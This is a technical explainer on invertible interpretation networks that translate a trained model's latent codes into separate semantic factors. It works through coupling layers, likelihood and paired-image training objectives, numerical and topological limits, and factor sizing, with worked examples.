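# Invertible neural networks for translating latent codes into semantic factors

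## Latent codes and the case for translating them invertibly

An invertible neural network is a network whose input can be computed exactly from its output, at least in ideal arithmetic. Since 2020 researchers have trained such networks on top of already trained networks. The original network turns an image or a sentence into a vector of numbers, and the invertible network translates that vector into separate groups of numbers, each meant to stand for one concept, such as colour or animal species. Because the translation works in both directions, a person can change one group, translate the result back into a vector, and see how the original network's output changes. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what trained networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs.

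In *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020) trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on randomly coloured handwritten digits. The encoder, E, compresses each image x into 64 numbers, z = E(x). These numbers are the latent code, which is what needs translating. The decoder, G, rebuilds an image from the code, so the whole model computes G(E(x)).

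One can cut almost any network this way. Esser and colleagues also cut ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that they had trained to distinguish kinds of animals by their faces, just after its last convolutional layer. There the latent code has 2048 numbers, and G produces class scores instead of a picture. In both models, G receives no information about the image except z. So if the rebuilt picture shows a green 7, the 64 numbers must encode both "green" and "7", but usually no single number encodes either one.

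### Distributed coding

Interpretability researchers call a code distributed when one concept uses many coordinates and one coordinate serves many concepts. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured both properties in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They studied its filters, small pattern detectors whose responses make up the code at a convolutional layer. They ran more than 60,000 images through the network, with labels for 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to whole scenes. For each concept, they compared the best single filter with a learned weighted sum of all the filters in the layer.

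In the last convolutional layer, the weighted sum matched or beat the best single filter for 88.1% of concepts when detecting whether the concept appears in the image, and for 75.7% when outlining it. Outlining worked best with 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

The evidence that concepts share filters is slightly weaker. One filter in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, but a sceptic could call that a single concept, "farm animal torso". About 15% of first-layer filters were the best available filter for 20 or more concepts in the outlining task, but that layer has so few filters that each would be the best for about eleven concepts on average anyway. Fong and Vedaldi's counting argument is stronger. A layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a complex scene, so at least some concepts have to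 share channels.

Language models raise the same problem. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and intervening on it changes the behaviour associated with both. They conclude that human-readable meaning may not line up with individual neurons at all, and that one has to look at the space of activations as a whole.

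Researchers have tried to train networks to keep each concept in its own place from the start. Esser and colleagues object that such constraints typically reduce performance, and that distributed coding helps a network cope with noise and variation, though for the second point they rely on older work and offer no test of their own. Such constraints also can't help with a model that has already been trained.

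### What probes and directions can do

The simplest tool for finding a concept in a latent code is a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed fitting a linear classifier to a layer's activations without changing the model. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes a score w·z + b, with the weights w and the offset b learned from training labels. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the classes became steadily easier to read off with depth. The probes misclassified 94% of validation images after the first residual block and 31% after the last.

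However, a probe that measures a factor does not show how to change it. The score w·z + b reduces 64 numbers to one, so a 63-dimensional set of codes shares any given score. Suppose someone wants the same digit in green. A probe for "green" can score any code they propose, but it does not determine which of the many high-scoring codes still contains the same digit in the same handwriting.

The natural fix is to pick a direction and move along it. *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) computes this direction as the mean code of faces with an attribute minus the mean code of faces without it. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) took the direction from a linear classifier. Their models were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random vectors into realistic images. They changed a code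 z to z + αn, where n is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and α sets the strength of the edit. With one vector per attribute, they could turn heads, add glasses and make faces look older without retraining the generator.

The recipe adds the same vector to every code, so it assumes that the concept follows the same straight direction everywhere in the space. Shen and colleagues explicitly assume that a flat boundary separates faces with an attribute from faces without it, and they tested this. Their boundaries correctly classified over 95% of 6,000 clear-cut validation samples, but accuracy over the whole set of 480,000 random samples ranged from 90.3% for head pose down to 75.3% for age. When a code was moved beyond a distance of about 5 from the boundary, the face no longer resembled the original. Correlated attributes are another problem for averaging, since the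 difference of means for "wearing lipstick" also picks up heavy makeup. Shen and colleagues reduced such entanglement by removing from one direction its component along the other, which again assumes that both concepts follow straight lines.

GANs are also a favourable case because their codes come from a Gaussian distribution by design. An arbitrary hidden layer offers no such regularity, which is Esser and colleagues' main objection to concept directions. Newer evidence from language models supports this objection. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The average activations for the seven answers lie around a loop in calendar order. When the researchers moved the activation from one day to another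 in a straight line, the path cut through the inside of the loop and the model's probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. When they moved it along a curve fitted through the seven averages, the probability passed through the days in order. For months of the year, distance between the model's natural outputs correlated at 0.89 with distance along the curve, but at only 0.53 with straight-line distance.

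This doesn't rule out a straight line for concepts like eyeglasses, but it does mean that we cannot assume one will work. Wurgaft and colleagues dealt with this by switching to coordinates in which the concept is simple, moving there, and mapping the result back. They did this for one concept at a time, using a curve fitted to that concept.

### Translating the whole code

Esser and colleagues had proposed doing this for the entire latent code at once. Their interpretation map, T, is an invertible network that takes all N numbers of z and returns N other numbers, divided into blocks. The original model stays frozen, and T never receives an image, only codes. An edit then takes five steps:

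1. Compute the latent code z = E(x).
2. Translate it to T(z).
3. Replace one block, for instance with the same block from another image.
4. Translate back through T⁻¹.
5. Let G continue from the new code as if nothing had happened.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one line:

z* = T⁻¹( T(z) with one factor replaced )

The model's new output is G(z*). For the coloured digits, Esser and colleagues gave 12 of the 64 numbers to the digit and 19 to the colour, which leaves 33 for everything else. To turn a red 3 green, one replaces its 19 colour numbers with those of any green digit and decodes the result. Swapping these 19 numbers in the translated code may change all 64 numbers in the original code, by different amounts for different starting images. The advantage over z + αn is that the path in z can be curved.

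Each of these blocks is a factor, a set of coordinates of T(z) meant to carry one concept and nothing else. Factors have different sizes because concepts differ in complexity. No list of named concepts covers everything in a code, but an invertible map must preserve all of it. The residual factor holds whatever the named concepts leave out, such as the slant of a digit and the thickness of its stroke. Without it, this detail would end up in the colour or digit blocks, and swapping colours would also change some of the handwriting.

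Disentanglement means achieving this separation, and it has two requirements. Each factor should vary with its own concept and stay constant when anything else changes. The factors should also be statistically independent, and Esser and colleagues further require each to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Independence justifies swapping factors, because any digit can then go with any colour. The Gaussian distribution makes it easy to draw new values for a factor or to move smoothly between two existing ones. Randomly coloured digits satisfy the independence requirement by construction, but lipstick and makeup are correlated, so requiring their factors to be independent conflicts with the data.

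The components of T had already been developed for other purposes. *NICE* (Dinh, Krueger and Bengio, 2014) used an invertible network as a density model, which assigns a probability density to each data point. The network turns images into independent variables with a simple distribution, and because it is invertible, the exact likelihood of each image can be computed. RealNVP (2016) and Glow (2018) extended this work with the coupling and normalisation layers that Esser and colleagues later reused. *i-RevNet* (2018) applied invertibility to classification. It matched the accuracy of ResNets of similar depth on ImageNet, even though its input can be recovered exactly from its last convolutional layer and many had believed that a good classifier has to discard information. By 2019, according to the short history in *Semantic Latent Alignment for Flow Matching with Invertible Bi-Lipschitz Adapters*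 (Nützel, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), others had already stacked invertible networks on frozen models, by fitting invertible density models to the codes of finished autoencoders. Esser and colleagues added a new purpose, which was to obtain factors that a person can name and edit. A sequel, *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020), examined what a network's code leaves out, and *Learning Disentangled Semantic Spaces of Explanations via Invertible Neural Networks* (2023) applied the approach to sentences.

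### Three claims that are easy to confuse

An invertible translation loses no information. Invertibility doesn't guarantee that each factor represents one concept or that the model itself uses that concept, though descriptions of the method tend to conflate these three claims.

**No information is lost.** If T is a bijection, T(z) determines z. Translating a code and then translating it back unchanged gives G exactly the input it would have received anyway, so the model's performance cannot suffer. T cannot recover whatever E discarded from the image, and invertibility doesn't guarantee that the new coordinates are easy to work in. Nützel and colleagues trained invertible maps on the codes of a frozen image autoencoder without limiting how far the maps could stretch the space. Although still invertible, the maps stretched some directions more than 360-fold, left nearly all the variation in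 a small fraction of the dimensions, and were useless for training an image generator.

Invertibility alone does not ensure that each factor carries one concept. The identity map, T(z) = z, is invertible, yet it leaves every concept as scattered across the code as before. Esser and colleagues state that without further constraints the meaning of a factor is unspecified. Training has to supply that meaning, in their case through pairs of images that share a concept, and how well each factor captures its concept has to be measured.

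A concept can be readable from a code even if the model doesn't use it. Alain and Bengio put probes on a digit classifier before training it and found that its random layers already cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. This concern is greater for more powerful probes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, quotes an earlier warning that a complex probe may infer features "that are not actually used by the network", and T is much more complex than a linear probe.

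Because T is invertible, one can replace the colour factor, map the result back into the model and see whether G's output changes, a test that a probe alone does not offer. But a successful edit alone cannot settle whether the concept was the model's own or whether a flexible enough T constructed it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, some bijection will match any given network to any given algorithm. In their experiments, trained maps made language models with random weights respond to such replacements exactly as a chosen grammatical algorithm predicts. The proof allows maps of unlimited power, whereas a real T is a finite network that Esser and colleagues trained for a different goal, so the result does not show that their factors are artefacts.

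## How the invertible network works and what its invertibility guarantees

A typical neural network layer cannot run backwards. The common ReLU function turns every negative number into zero, so an output of zero could have come from −1 or −5. The interpretation map T therefore uses invertible layers from normalizing flows, a family of density models that includes NICE and Glow. According to Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024) in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, such a network needs an inverse and a Jacobian determinant that are both quick to compute, and it must be flexible enough to reshape complicated distributions. The Jacobian determinant is the factor by which the map locally stretches or shrinks volume.

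Esser and colleagues meet these requirements with a stack of blocks, each containing a normalisation layer, a coupling layer and a shuffle. Each layer is invertible, so undoing them in reverse order inverts the whole stack.

### Inside one block

The normalisation layer multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Its inverse subtracts the shift and divides by the scale. The initial scale and shift give every coordinate a mean of zero and a variance of one on the first batch of training codes. Training then adjusts them like any other weights.

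The coupling layer does most of the work. It splits its input into two halves, h = (h1, h2), and changes one after the other:

h̃1 = h1 · s1(h2) + t1(h2)

h̃2 = h2 · s2(h̃1) + t2(h̃1)

Here s1, t1, s2 and t2 are ordinary fully connected networks, and the multiplication runs coordinate by coordinate. To go back, one solves the second line for h2 and then the first line for h1:

h2 = (h̃2 − t2(h̃1)) / s2(h̃1)

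h1 = (h̃1 − t1(h2)) / s1(h2)

The inverse runs all four inner networks forward on inputs that are already available, so none of them needs to be invertible and they can be arbitrarily complex. The scales must never be zero, because the inverse divides by them. If s1(h2) were zero, every value of h1 would give the same output, and h1 could not be recovered. Designers usually keep the scales positive by passing them through an exponential or sigmoid function.

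The shuffle reorders the coordinates with a fixed, randomly chosen permutation. Without it, every block would split the coordinates into the same two halves, and two coordinates in the same half could affect each other only through the other half. Some flows use a learned rotation instead. In principle this adds no expressive power, since a fixed number of coupling blocks with plain permutations can reproduce any rotation, as Draxler and colleagues point out.

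For codes of 64 or 256 numbers, Esser and colleagues used 12 blocks, which contain 48 inner networks in total, with hidden layers of 512 units. For ResNet-50's codes of 2,048 numbers, they used 6 blocks with hidden layers of 2,048 units.

### A worked example

Take a vector of two numbers, h = (2, 1), so that each half is a single number. Let s1(u) = 1 + u², t1(u) = 3u, s2(u) = 2 and t2(u) = u. Since h2 = 1, the first scale is 2 and the first shift is 3:

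h̃1 = 2 · 2 + 3 = 7

h̃2 = 1 · 2 + 7 = 9

The output is (7, 9). The inverse first recovers h2 = (9 − 7) / 2 = 1, then h1 = (7 − 3) / 2 = 2. s1 is not invertible, since s1(1) and s1(−1) are both 2, but the inverse only evaluates s1 at the recovered h2.

The example also shows how volume changes. The first line stretches the first coordinate by 2 and the second line stretches the second coordinate by 2, so a tiny square around (2, 1) becomes a parallelogram with four times the area. The shifts slant the square without changing its area. The log-determinant is therefore ln 2 + ln 2 = ln 4, or about 1.39. The full matrix of derivatives at this point has rows (2, 7) and (2, 9), so its determinant is also 18 − 14 = 4.

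The log-determinant of a coupling layer is the sum of the logarithms of its scales. Computing the determinant of an arbitrary map on 2,048 numbers takes billions of operations per code, but a coupling layer only adds 2,048 logarithms that it has already mostly computed. The same rule gives the normalisation layer's log-determinant, and the shuffle leaves volume unchanged.

### From volume to a training objective

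Suppose the codes in a tiny region of volume V around z have total probability p(z) · V. T carries this region to one around T(z), whose volume is |det T′(z)| · V, where T′(z) is the matrix of derivatives. The same codes are inside, so the probability is the same. If q is the density in the new coordinates, then

p(z) = q(T(z)) · |det T′(z)|

This is the change-of-variables formula. To get the unsupervised objective, let q be the standard Gaussian, whose density at u is proportional to exp(−½‖u‖²). Then take the negative logarithm and drop the constant:

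loss(z) = ½‖T(z)‖² − log |det T′(z)|

Training minimises the average of this loss over the codes of many inputs, which amounts to maximising their likelihood. It needs no labels.

Shrinking T's outputs lowers the first term of the loss but raises the second. In the example, T maps (2, 1) to (7, 9), which is far from the centre of a standard Gaussian, so the loss is ½(49 + 81) − 1.39, or about 63.6. Adding a layer that divides both coordinates by 10 would cut the first term to 0.65 but also shrink area by a factor of 100, giving a total loss of about 3.87. Dividing by 100 would bring the output almost to the origin, but the loss would rise to 7.83. The determinant term thus prevents T from collapsing all codes onto one point.

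In the 2020 paper, Esser and colleagues put a minus sign before the squared norm in this objective. Minimising that version would push the outputs towards infinity, since both terms would fall without limit. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because their loss for training pairs has the correct sign. They also leave out the factor ½, which is harmless because it only changes the variance of the target Gaussian from 1 to ½. *Making Sense of CNNs* prints the signs and the factor correctly.

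The loss measures the divergence between the true distribution of codes and the model's distribution, which Draxler and colleagues show equals the divergence between T's actual outputs and the Gaussian. One can therefore test the fit by drawing Gaussian vectors, applying T⁻¹ and decoding the results. Esser and colleagues did this with autoencoders and scored the images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better matches. On celebrity faces they reached 20.2, against 30.3 for the best of five earlier generative models. The difference was smaller on plain handwritten digits, at 6.4 against 6.7. These scores show that T can make the codes roughly Gaussian, but rotating a Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so the objective cannot determine which coordinates should carry which concept.

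### Other ways to build a bijection

Coupling layers are one of several invertible designs, which differ mainly in how hard they are to invert and how freely they can change volume.

| Map | Inverse | Volume change | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine coupling | Subtract and divide | Product of the scales | Small scales make the inverse unstable |
| Reversible residual network | Subtract | None | Cannot adjust volume |
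| Invertible residual network | Repeated approximation | Estimated from a series | Each layer may bend space only moderately |
| Continuous flow | Run the motion backwards | Added up along the path | Needs many small numerical steps |
| Orthogonal matrix | Transpose the matrix | None | Can only rotate and reflect |

A reversible residual network is a coupling network with every scale set to 1, so it shifts values without rescaling them. An invertible residual network computes y = x + g(x), where g must shrink all distances. To invert it, one starts from a guess for x and repeatedly replaces it with y − g(x), which converges because g shrinks distances. In a continuous flow, a network assigns a velocity to each point, and the code follows these velocities for a fixed time. Reversing the velocities for the same length of time recovers the original code.

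An orthogonal matrix is the easiest map to understand. It cannot bend space, so it cannot create structure that way, but it also cannot straighten a concept that follows a curve. For example, it can rotate the loop of weekdays to lie in two coordinates, but it cannot change the loop's shape. To test whether a network carries out a given algorithm, researchers use both orthogonal matrices and invertible networks to relate its activations to the algorithm's variables.

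Volume-preserving maps can move regions of high and low density around, but they cannot make a dense region less dense, which limits how well they can map data to a Gaussian. Draxler and colleagues prove that such flows, however large, cannot approximate every distribution when error is measured by the divergence that training minimises. For a distribution with two peaks, even the best possible volume-preserving map gave both peaks the wrong density. They use this limitation to explain why RealNVP, whose coupling layers can scale as well as add, outperforms the older NICE, which can only add.

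### What invertibility guarantees exactly

If nothing is edited, T⁻¹(T(z)) = z, so G(T⁻¹(T(z))) = G(z) and the model's output stays the same. In exact arithmetic, this holds even for inputs unlike the training data.

An invertible T with random weights would also leave performance unchanged, so this result, which Esser and colleagues emphasise, is not evidence that the translation is good.

Invertibility also guarantees less after an edit. Each edited vector still corresponds to exactly one code, because T maps the whole space onto itself. But that code may lie in a region that E never reaches, in which case G receives an input unlike any it was trained on. Whether edited codes stay close to those G was trained on depends on how well T has learned the distribution.

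Invertibility also fixes the number of dimensions. A continuous map with a continuous inverse must have as many outputs as inputs, so T always turns 2,048 numbers into 2,048 numbers. Any coordinate added to one factor must therefore come from another, and T cannot discard coordinates that hold nothing of interest. Some flows add dimensions by padding the input with zeros, but according to Draxler and colleagues, they usually lose the exact inverse and the simple likelihood formula.

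### When rounding errors break the inverse

Computers round the result of every operation. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, studied how this rounding affects the inverse. If the forward pass is off by δ, the recovered input can be off by up to L · δ plus the rounding error from the inverse pass, where L is the largest factor by which the inverse stretches any distance.

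In one toy example, every coupling layer multiplies one coordinate by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Each layer shrinks the differences between input values to a tenth of their size, so each inverse layer multiplies the accumulated rounding error by ten. In single precision, about eight such layers erase the original value completely. Layers that only add did not have this problem.

This also happens in trained networks. Behrmann and colleagues took a Glow model, a flow built from affine coupling layers, that had been trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and ran images through it and back. New CIFAR-10 images came back with an average error of only 0.00006. When the input was random noise, the inverse returned infinite values every time. It also failed on 37% of texture images and 25% of photographs of places, but never on photographs of house numbers. A Residual Flow, a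 stable design built from invertible residual layers, never failed on any of these collections, but its error on CIFAR-10 was about 460 times larger than Glow's.

The unsupervised objective offers some protection against extreme distortion by T. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the factors by which T stretches space in different directions. A logarithm falls toward negative infinity as its argument approaches zero, so the loss rises steeply if T nearly flattens any direction. The squared norm discourages extreme stretching. But both effects operate only around the training codes.

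This matters for editing because an edit applies T⁻¹ to vectors that no real input produced. Swapping factors between two images should be fairly safe if the factors are independent and Gaussian, but pushing one factor to an extreme value is riskier. Behrmann and colleagues found failures even on vectors drawn from the Gaussian itself, where a flow trained on faces produced images with undefined pixels after showing no sign of the problem during training.

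Maps trained with a different objective lack even the local protection. In the same study, a classifier made of affine coupling layers reached 89.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it shrank one direction by a factor of about 500 billion, and its inverse returned infinite values. Adding the flow loss with a small weight reduced the reconstruction error to 0.0013, with an accuracy of 89.7%.

An interpretation map with 6 or 12 blocks has fewer layers in which errors can grow than the image flows and classifiers that Behrmann and colleagues tested. Limiting the scales to between 0.5 and 1 made the inverse more stable in their experiments, but it did not guarantee stability far from the data. Checking the round trip through the network and its inverse takes little compute, and one should still do it on edited vectors as well as ordinary codes.

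### Rings, clusters and universality

Even with perfect arithmetic, T cannot give the codes an arbitrary shape, because T and T⁻¹ are both continuous. They can stretch and bend space but cannot tear it or glue parts of it together.

If all codes lie in a flat ring with an empty middle, T cannot turn that ring into a round blob. In a blob, we can tighten any loop of string to a point. If T turned the ring into a blob, we could carry this motion back through T⁻¹ and tighten a loop laid around the ring to a point without leaving the ring, which the empty middle makes impossible.

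T can still come close by making the hole very small. The loss may then be very low, but the hole remains, and a straight path between two factor values may pass through it. Decoding a point in the hole gives a code from the empty middle. This could well matter in practice, because Wurgaft and colleagues found a loop for days of the week, although their loop consists of seven averages rather than a continuous ring.

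Separate clusters cause a similar problem. Digit classes such as 3 and 8 have nothing between them, but a Gaussian factor has no gaps, so T has to pull the clusters together until only thin seams remain. The inverse must then stretch these seams enormously, so the topological limit makes the numerical one worse. Behrmann and colleagues saw signs of this in a checkerboard-shaped distribution, where reconstruction errors were larger along the edges of the squares.

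This appears to contradict the theorems showing that coupling flows are universal. According to Draxler and colleagues, Teshima and colleagues proved in 2020 that coupling flows can approximate any invertible function on a bounded region, and therefore any distribution. However, the proof needs layers that are nearly discontinuous, which makes them numerically fragile.

Draxler and colleagues give a proof that uses better-behaved layers and adds one block at a time. Each new block rotates the data and splits the coordinates into two halves. It then shifts and rescales one half so that it has a mean of zero and a variance of one for every value of the other half. Every correction lowers the loss, and the loss can only fall by a finite amount, so the corrections must shrink towards zero. If no rotation leaves anything to correct, the distribution must already be a standard Gaussian.

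The theorem covers continuous densities that are positive everywhere and have finite mean and variance, which excludes a ring with an empty middle. If the middle contains even a tiny amount of probability, the codes fill the whole plane, just as a Gaussian does, and there is no hole for T to remove. The theorem also guarantees only that longer sequences of blocks get closer and closer to a match. The topological argument is therefore compatible with the universality theorems, since it rules out an exact match for a true ring and they guarantee an approximate one for a slightly blurred ring.

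For a real T, the theorem is weaker than "universal" suggests. It doesn't specify how many blocks are needed, so 12 may be too few. Each block can stretch distances by at most a chosen factor L, but n blocks together can stretch them by up to Lⁿ, which is 4,096 for L = 2 and 12 blocks. The proof also measures progress by how much one more block could improve the fit, and Draxler and colleagues only conjecture that the training loss converges too.

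### Codes on a thin surface

The change-of-variables formula assumes that the codes have a density in all N dimensions. A trained model's codes often come close to violating this assumption because they lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions.

Suppose every code has the form (a, 0), and let T multiply the second coordinate by k. The output is still (a, 0), so the squared norm doesn't change. The log-determinant, however, is ln k, so increasing k raises the likelihood and lowers the loss without limit, even though T learns nothing about the codes.

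Adding noise solves the problem. If the second coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best value of k is exactly 100, because a larger k would increase the squared-norm term by more than the log-determinant term. This is why *Making Sense of CNNs* uses a noisy encoder, which outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate and draws the code at random. The image generator BigGAN represents its 1,000 class labels as isolated points in a 128-dimensional space, so Rombach, Esser and Ommer first spread out the points with a small additional autoencoder. The drawback of adding noise is that half of T's output in the two-coordinate example is magnified noise.

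Recent image generators show how much this hurts results at scale. *SRC-Flow* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trained flows on the features of DINOv2, a widely used vision network that describes each patch of an image with 768 numbers. Just 32 directions accounted for 99.06% of the variance in these features. A flow trained on all 768 numbers reached an FID of 3.58 (lower is better). The same kind of flow reached 1.65 when a learned network first compressed each patch to 32 numbers. Nearly doubling the width of the flow on the full features only improved its FID to 3.54, so a lack of capacity was probably not the main problem. Noise was essential here too, and flows trained without it converged poorly.

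Compressing a code before interpreting it doesn't always help much, and it can discard small variations that carry important information. Keeping just the 32 strongest directions, without a learned compressor, gave an FID of 3.31, hardly better than the full features. The learned compressor also lost information, since a separate classifier recognised 82.6% of images rebuilt from the full features but only 69.1% of those rebuilt from the 32 numbers. A map that works on a compressed code therefore no longer guarantees that nothing is lost. That loss may be acceptable for image generation, but someone who wants to know what a model has encoded could lose the information they are looking for.

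A flow that fits the data better doesn't necessarily capture its semantics better, either. In *Flowing Backwards*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well a flow can classify images by checking which class label would raise the likelihood fastest. They trained one flow on the codes of an image autoencoder by likelihood alone. Between 400,000 and 1 million training steps, the FID of its generated images improved from 13.82 to 13.05, but its classification accuracy fell from 46.0% to 40.2%. When they also trained the flow's internal features to match those of a pretrained vision network, accuracy after 1 million steps was 56.2% and the images were slightly better. These flows are large generators, not interpretation maps, but they train on the same likelihood objective. In this case, the semantic improvement came from an outside signal.

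## Training the map on pairs that share a concept

Training on likelihood alone does not determine which coordinates carry which concept. Esser and colleagues add that information through pairs of images that share one concept, F, and are assumed to be otherwise unrelated. A pair for "digit" could be two 3s in different colours and handwriting, and a pair for "species" could be two animals of the same species. Nobody has to label the digit or species, because training uses only the fact that it is the same in both images.

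### Drawing the pairs

For coloured digits, the code that Esser and colleagues released picks an image and chooses "digit" or "colour" at random. For a digit pair, it draws another image of the same digit and gives each image its own random colour. For a colour pair, it draws a second image of any digit and gives both images the same colour. About one colour pair in ten therefore also shares a digit by chance. This is correct because the method assumes that the two digits in a colour pair are unrelated, and requiring them to differ would break that assumption.

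For faces, the pairs come from the yes-or-no labels in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. *Making Sense of CNNs* defines "smiling" through pairs in which both people smile or neither does, and treats black hair, glasses, gender, beard and age the same way. The released code picks the second face at random from those that match the first on a single label.

A single T learns all the concepts, since the shared concept changes from pair to pair.

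### The loss for a pair

Let a = T(zᵃ) and b = T(zᵇ) be the translated codes of the two images. Each alone should follow a standard Gaussian, as before. Within a pair, each coordinate of factor F should have a correlation of ρ with its counterpart in the other image, and the remaining coordinates should have no correlation with theirs. Esser and colleagues set ρ to 0.9.

If a and b are standard Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, then b given a has a mean of ρa and a variance of 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.9, the mean is 0.9a and the variance is 0.19. In the other factors, a and b are independent, so b keeps a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 when a is known.

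The density of the pair is the density of a times the density of b given a. Taking the negative logarithm, adding the determinant terms from the change-of-variables formula and dropping constants gives the loss:

loss = ½ · [ Σ_F (b − ρa)² / (1 − ρ²) + Σ_other b² + Σ_all a² ] − log |det T′(zᵃ)| − log |det T′(zᵇ)|

Σ_F sums over the coordinates of the shared factor, Σ_other over the remaining coordinates, and Σ_all over every coordinate. *Making Sense of CNNs* gives the loss in this form, and the released code for the 2020 paper computes it the same way.

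The term with ρ is small if the shared factor of b is close to the value predicted from the shared factor of a. The other two sums keep all coordinates of a and the remaining coordinates of b close to zero. The determinant terms again keep T from mapping all images to one point.

The formula looks as if it treats the two images differently, but swapping them changes nothing. For a shared coordinate, the terms add up to

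(b − ρa)² / (1 − ρ²) + a² = (a + b)² / (2(1 + ρ)) + (a − b)² / (2(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9, the denominators on the right are 3.8 and 0.2, so the squared difference between the two images has 19 times the weight of their squared sum.

### A worked pair

Take two factors with one coordinate each, and let the first be shared. If a = (1, 0.5) and b = (0.8, −1), the loss before the determinant terms is

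½ · [ (0.8 − 0.9)² / 0.19 + (−1)² + 1² + 0.5² ] = ½ · [ 0.05 + 1 + 1.25 ] ≈ 1.15

Now change the shared coordinate of b from 0.8 to −0.8. It is just as far from zero as before, but on the wrong side:

½ · [ (−0.8 − 0.9)² / 0.19 + (−1)² + 1² + 0.5² ] = ½ · [ 15.21 + 1 + 1.25 ] ≈ 8.73

Changing the second coordinate of b from −1 to 1 would not change the loss. No term in the loss penalizes the images for agreeing in a factor they are not supposed to share, so training can separate the concepts only indirectly.

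Because F has a fixed size, the loss is lowest when F contains what partners agree on. Suppose the codes have one coordinate on which partners correlate at 0.9 and one on which they are unrelated, both with a variance of one. If T puts the correlated coordinate into F, the loss terms for b average 0.5 for each coordinate. If T puts the unrelated coordinate into F instead, its term averages 4.76, while the term for the correlated coordinate, now outside F, still averages 0.5.

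This also keeps the named factors separate. Digit information in the colour factor raises the loss on colour pairs, whose digits are unrelated. The residual factor lacks this protection because no pair in this set-up has it as the shared factor. If the digit factor is too small to hold all the digit information, the rest can stay in the residual without raising the loss.

Pairs determine very little about the coordinates within a factor. Rotating the digit coordinates of both images in the same way leaves the loss unchanged, so individual coordinates have no fixed meaning. Separate theorems on pair supervision address whether pairs determine the blocks.

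### The correlation parameter

A correlation of 1 would require partners to have identical values in F, and the loss would divide by zero. Esser and colleagues chose 0.9 to allow for some poor pairs in the training set. If the correlation is 0.9, the difference between partners in a shared coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 1.41 for unrelated images.

Raising the correlation above ρ also does not improve the training objective. To bring partners closer together, T must shrink the differences between them, which lowers the log-determinants. If the codes allow a perfect fit, the best correlation is exactly ρ.

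*Making Sense of CNNs* describes ρ as the balance between similarity in the shared factor and independence elsewhere. Both papers give ρ = 0.9 for all experiments, but every pair-training configuration in the released code of Esser and colleagues uses 0.975. The higher value raises the weight of the shared term, 1/(1 − ρ²), from 5.3 to 20.3. In the worked example, the pair on the wrong side would have a loss of 33 instead of 8.73.

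### How many coordinates a concept gets

T cannot add coordinates, so Esser and colleagues have to divide the existing ones among the factors before training. They aim to give more coordinates to concepts that the model captures well. If E preserves a concept, the codes zᵃ and zᵇ of two images that share it should have information in common. Measuring that information directly is hard in many dimensions, so they assume the codes are Gaussian and use the correlations between them instead.

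The paper defines a concept's score, s_F, as the sum of these correlations over all N coordinates of the code. The residual factor gets the highest possible score, N. Each factor then gets a share of the N coordinates proportional to the exponential of its score, rounded down.

This formula cannot have produced the reported sizes. If the pairs for a concept had a correlation of 0.9 in each of 64 coordinates, the concept would score 57.6 and the residual would score 64. The concept's share of the coordinates would then be about e^(−6.4), or 0.2%. This is a tenth of one coordinate, which rounds down to zero.

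The released code instead adds up the covariances between partners over all coordinates and divides by the total variance of the codes. The result is an average correlation weighted by each coordinate's variance. The residual gets a score of 1. The table lists the sizes for coloured digits and the approximate scores that produce them under this rule. The middle row comes from the instructions that Esser and colleagues published with their code, and describes a separately released autoencoder.

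| Model (64 coordinates) | Digit | Colour | Residual | Digit score | Colour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder in the paper | 12 | 19 | 33 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Released autoencoder | 13 | 17 | 34 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Digit classifier | 22 | 11 | 31 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.1 |

The scores are easier to interpret than the sizes. The two members of a pair share only the concept, so the covariance between their codes equals the variance of the average code across values of the concept. The autoencoder's colour score of about 0.5 therefore means that colour accounts for roughly half the variance in its codes. Colour accounts for almost none of the variance in the classifier's codes, which makes sense because the classifier only has to recognise digits.

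The sizes hide much of this contrast because even a concept with a score of zero is assigned coordinates. With two concepts and 64 coordinates, a concept absent from the code still gets between 9 and 13. The classifier's 11 colour coordinates are about what colour would get if the classifier had discarded it completely. With the 2,048 numbers of ResNet-50, the same rule would give a discarded concept at least 318.

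A low score doesn't prove that the concept is absent, either. The autoencoder's digit score is close to zero, yet its decoder redraws the right digit, so the code must contain that information. Correlation only detects concepts that shift the average code. If the codes of one class formed a small ring and the codes of another formed a large ring around the same centre, the classes would be easy to tell apart, but the score would be zero.

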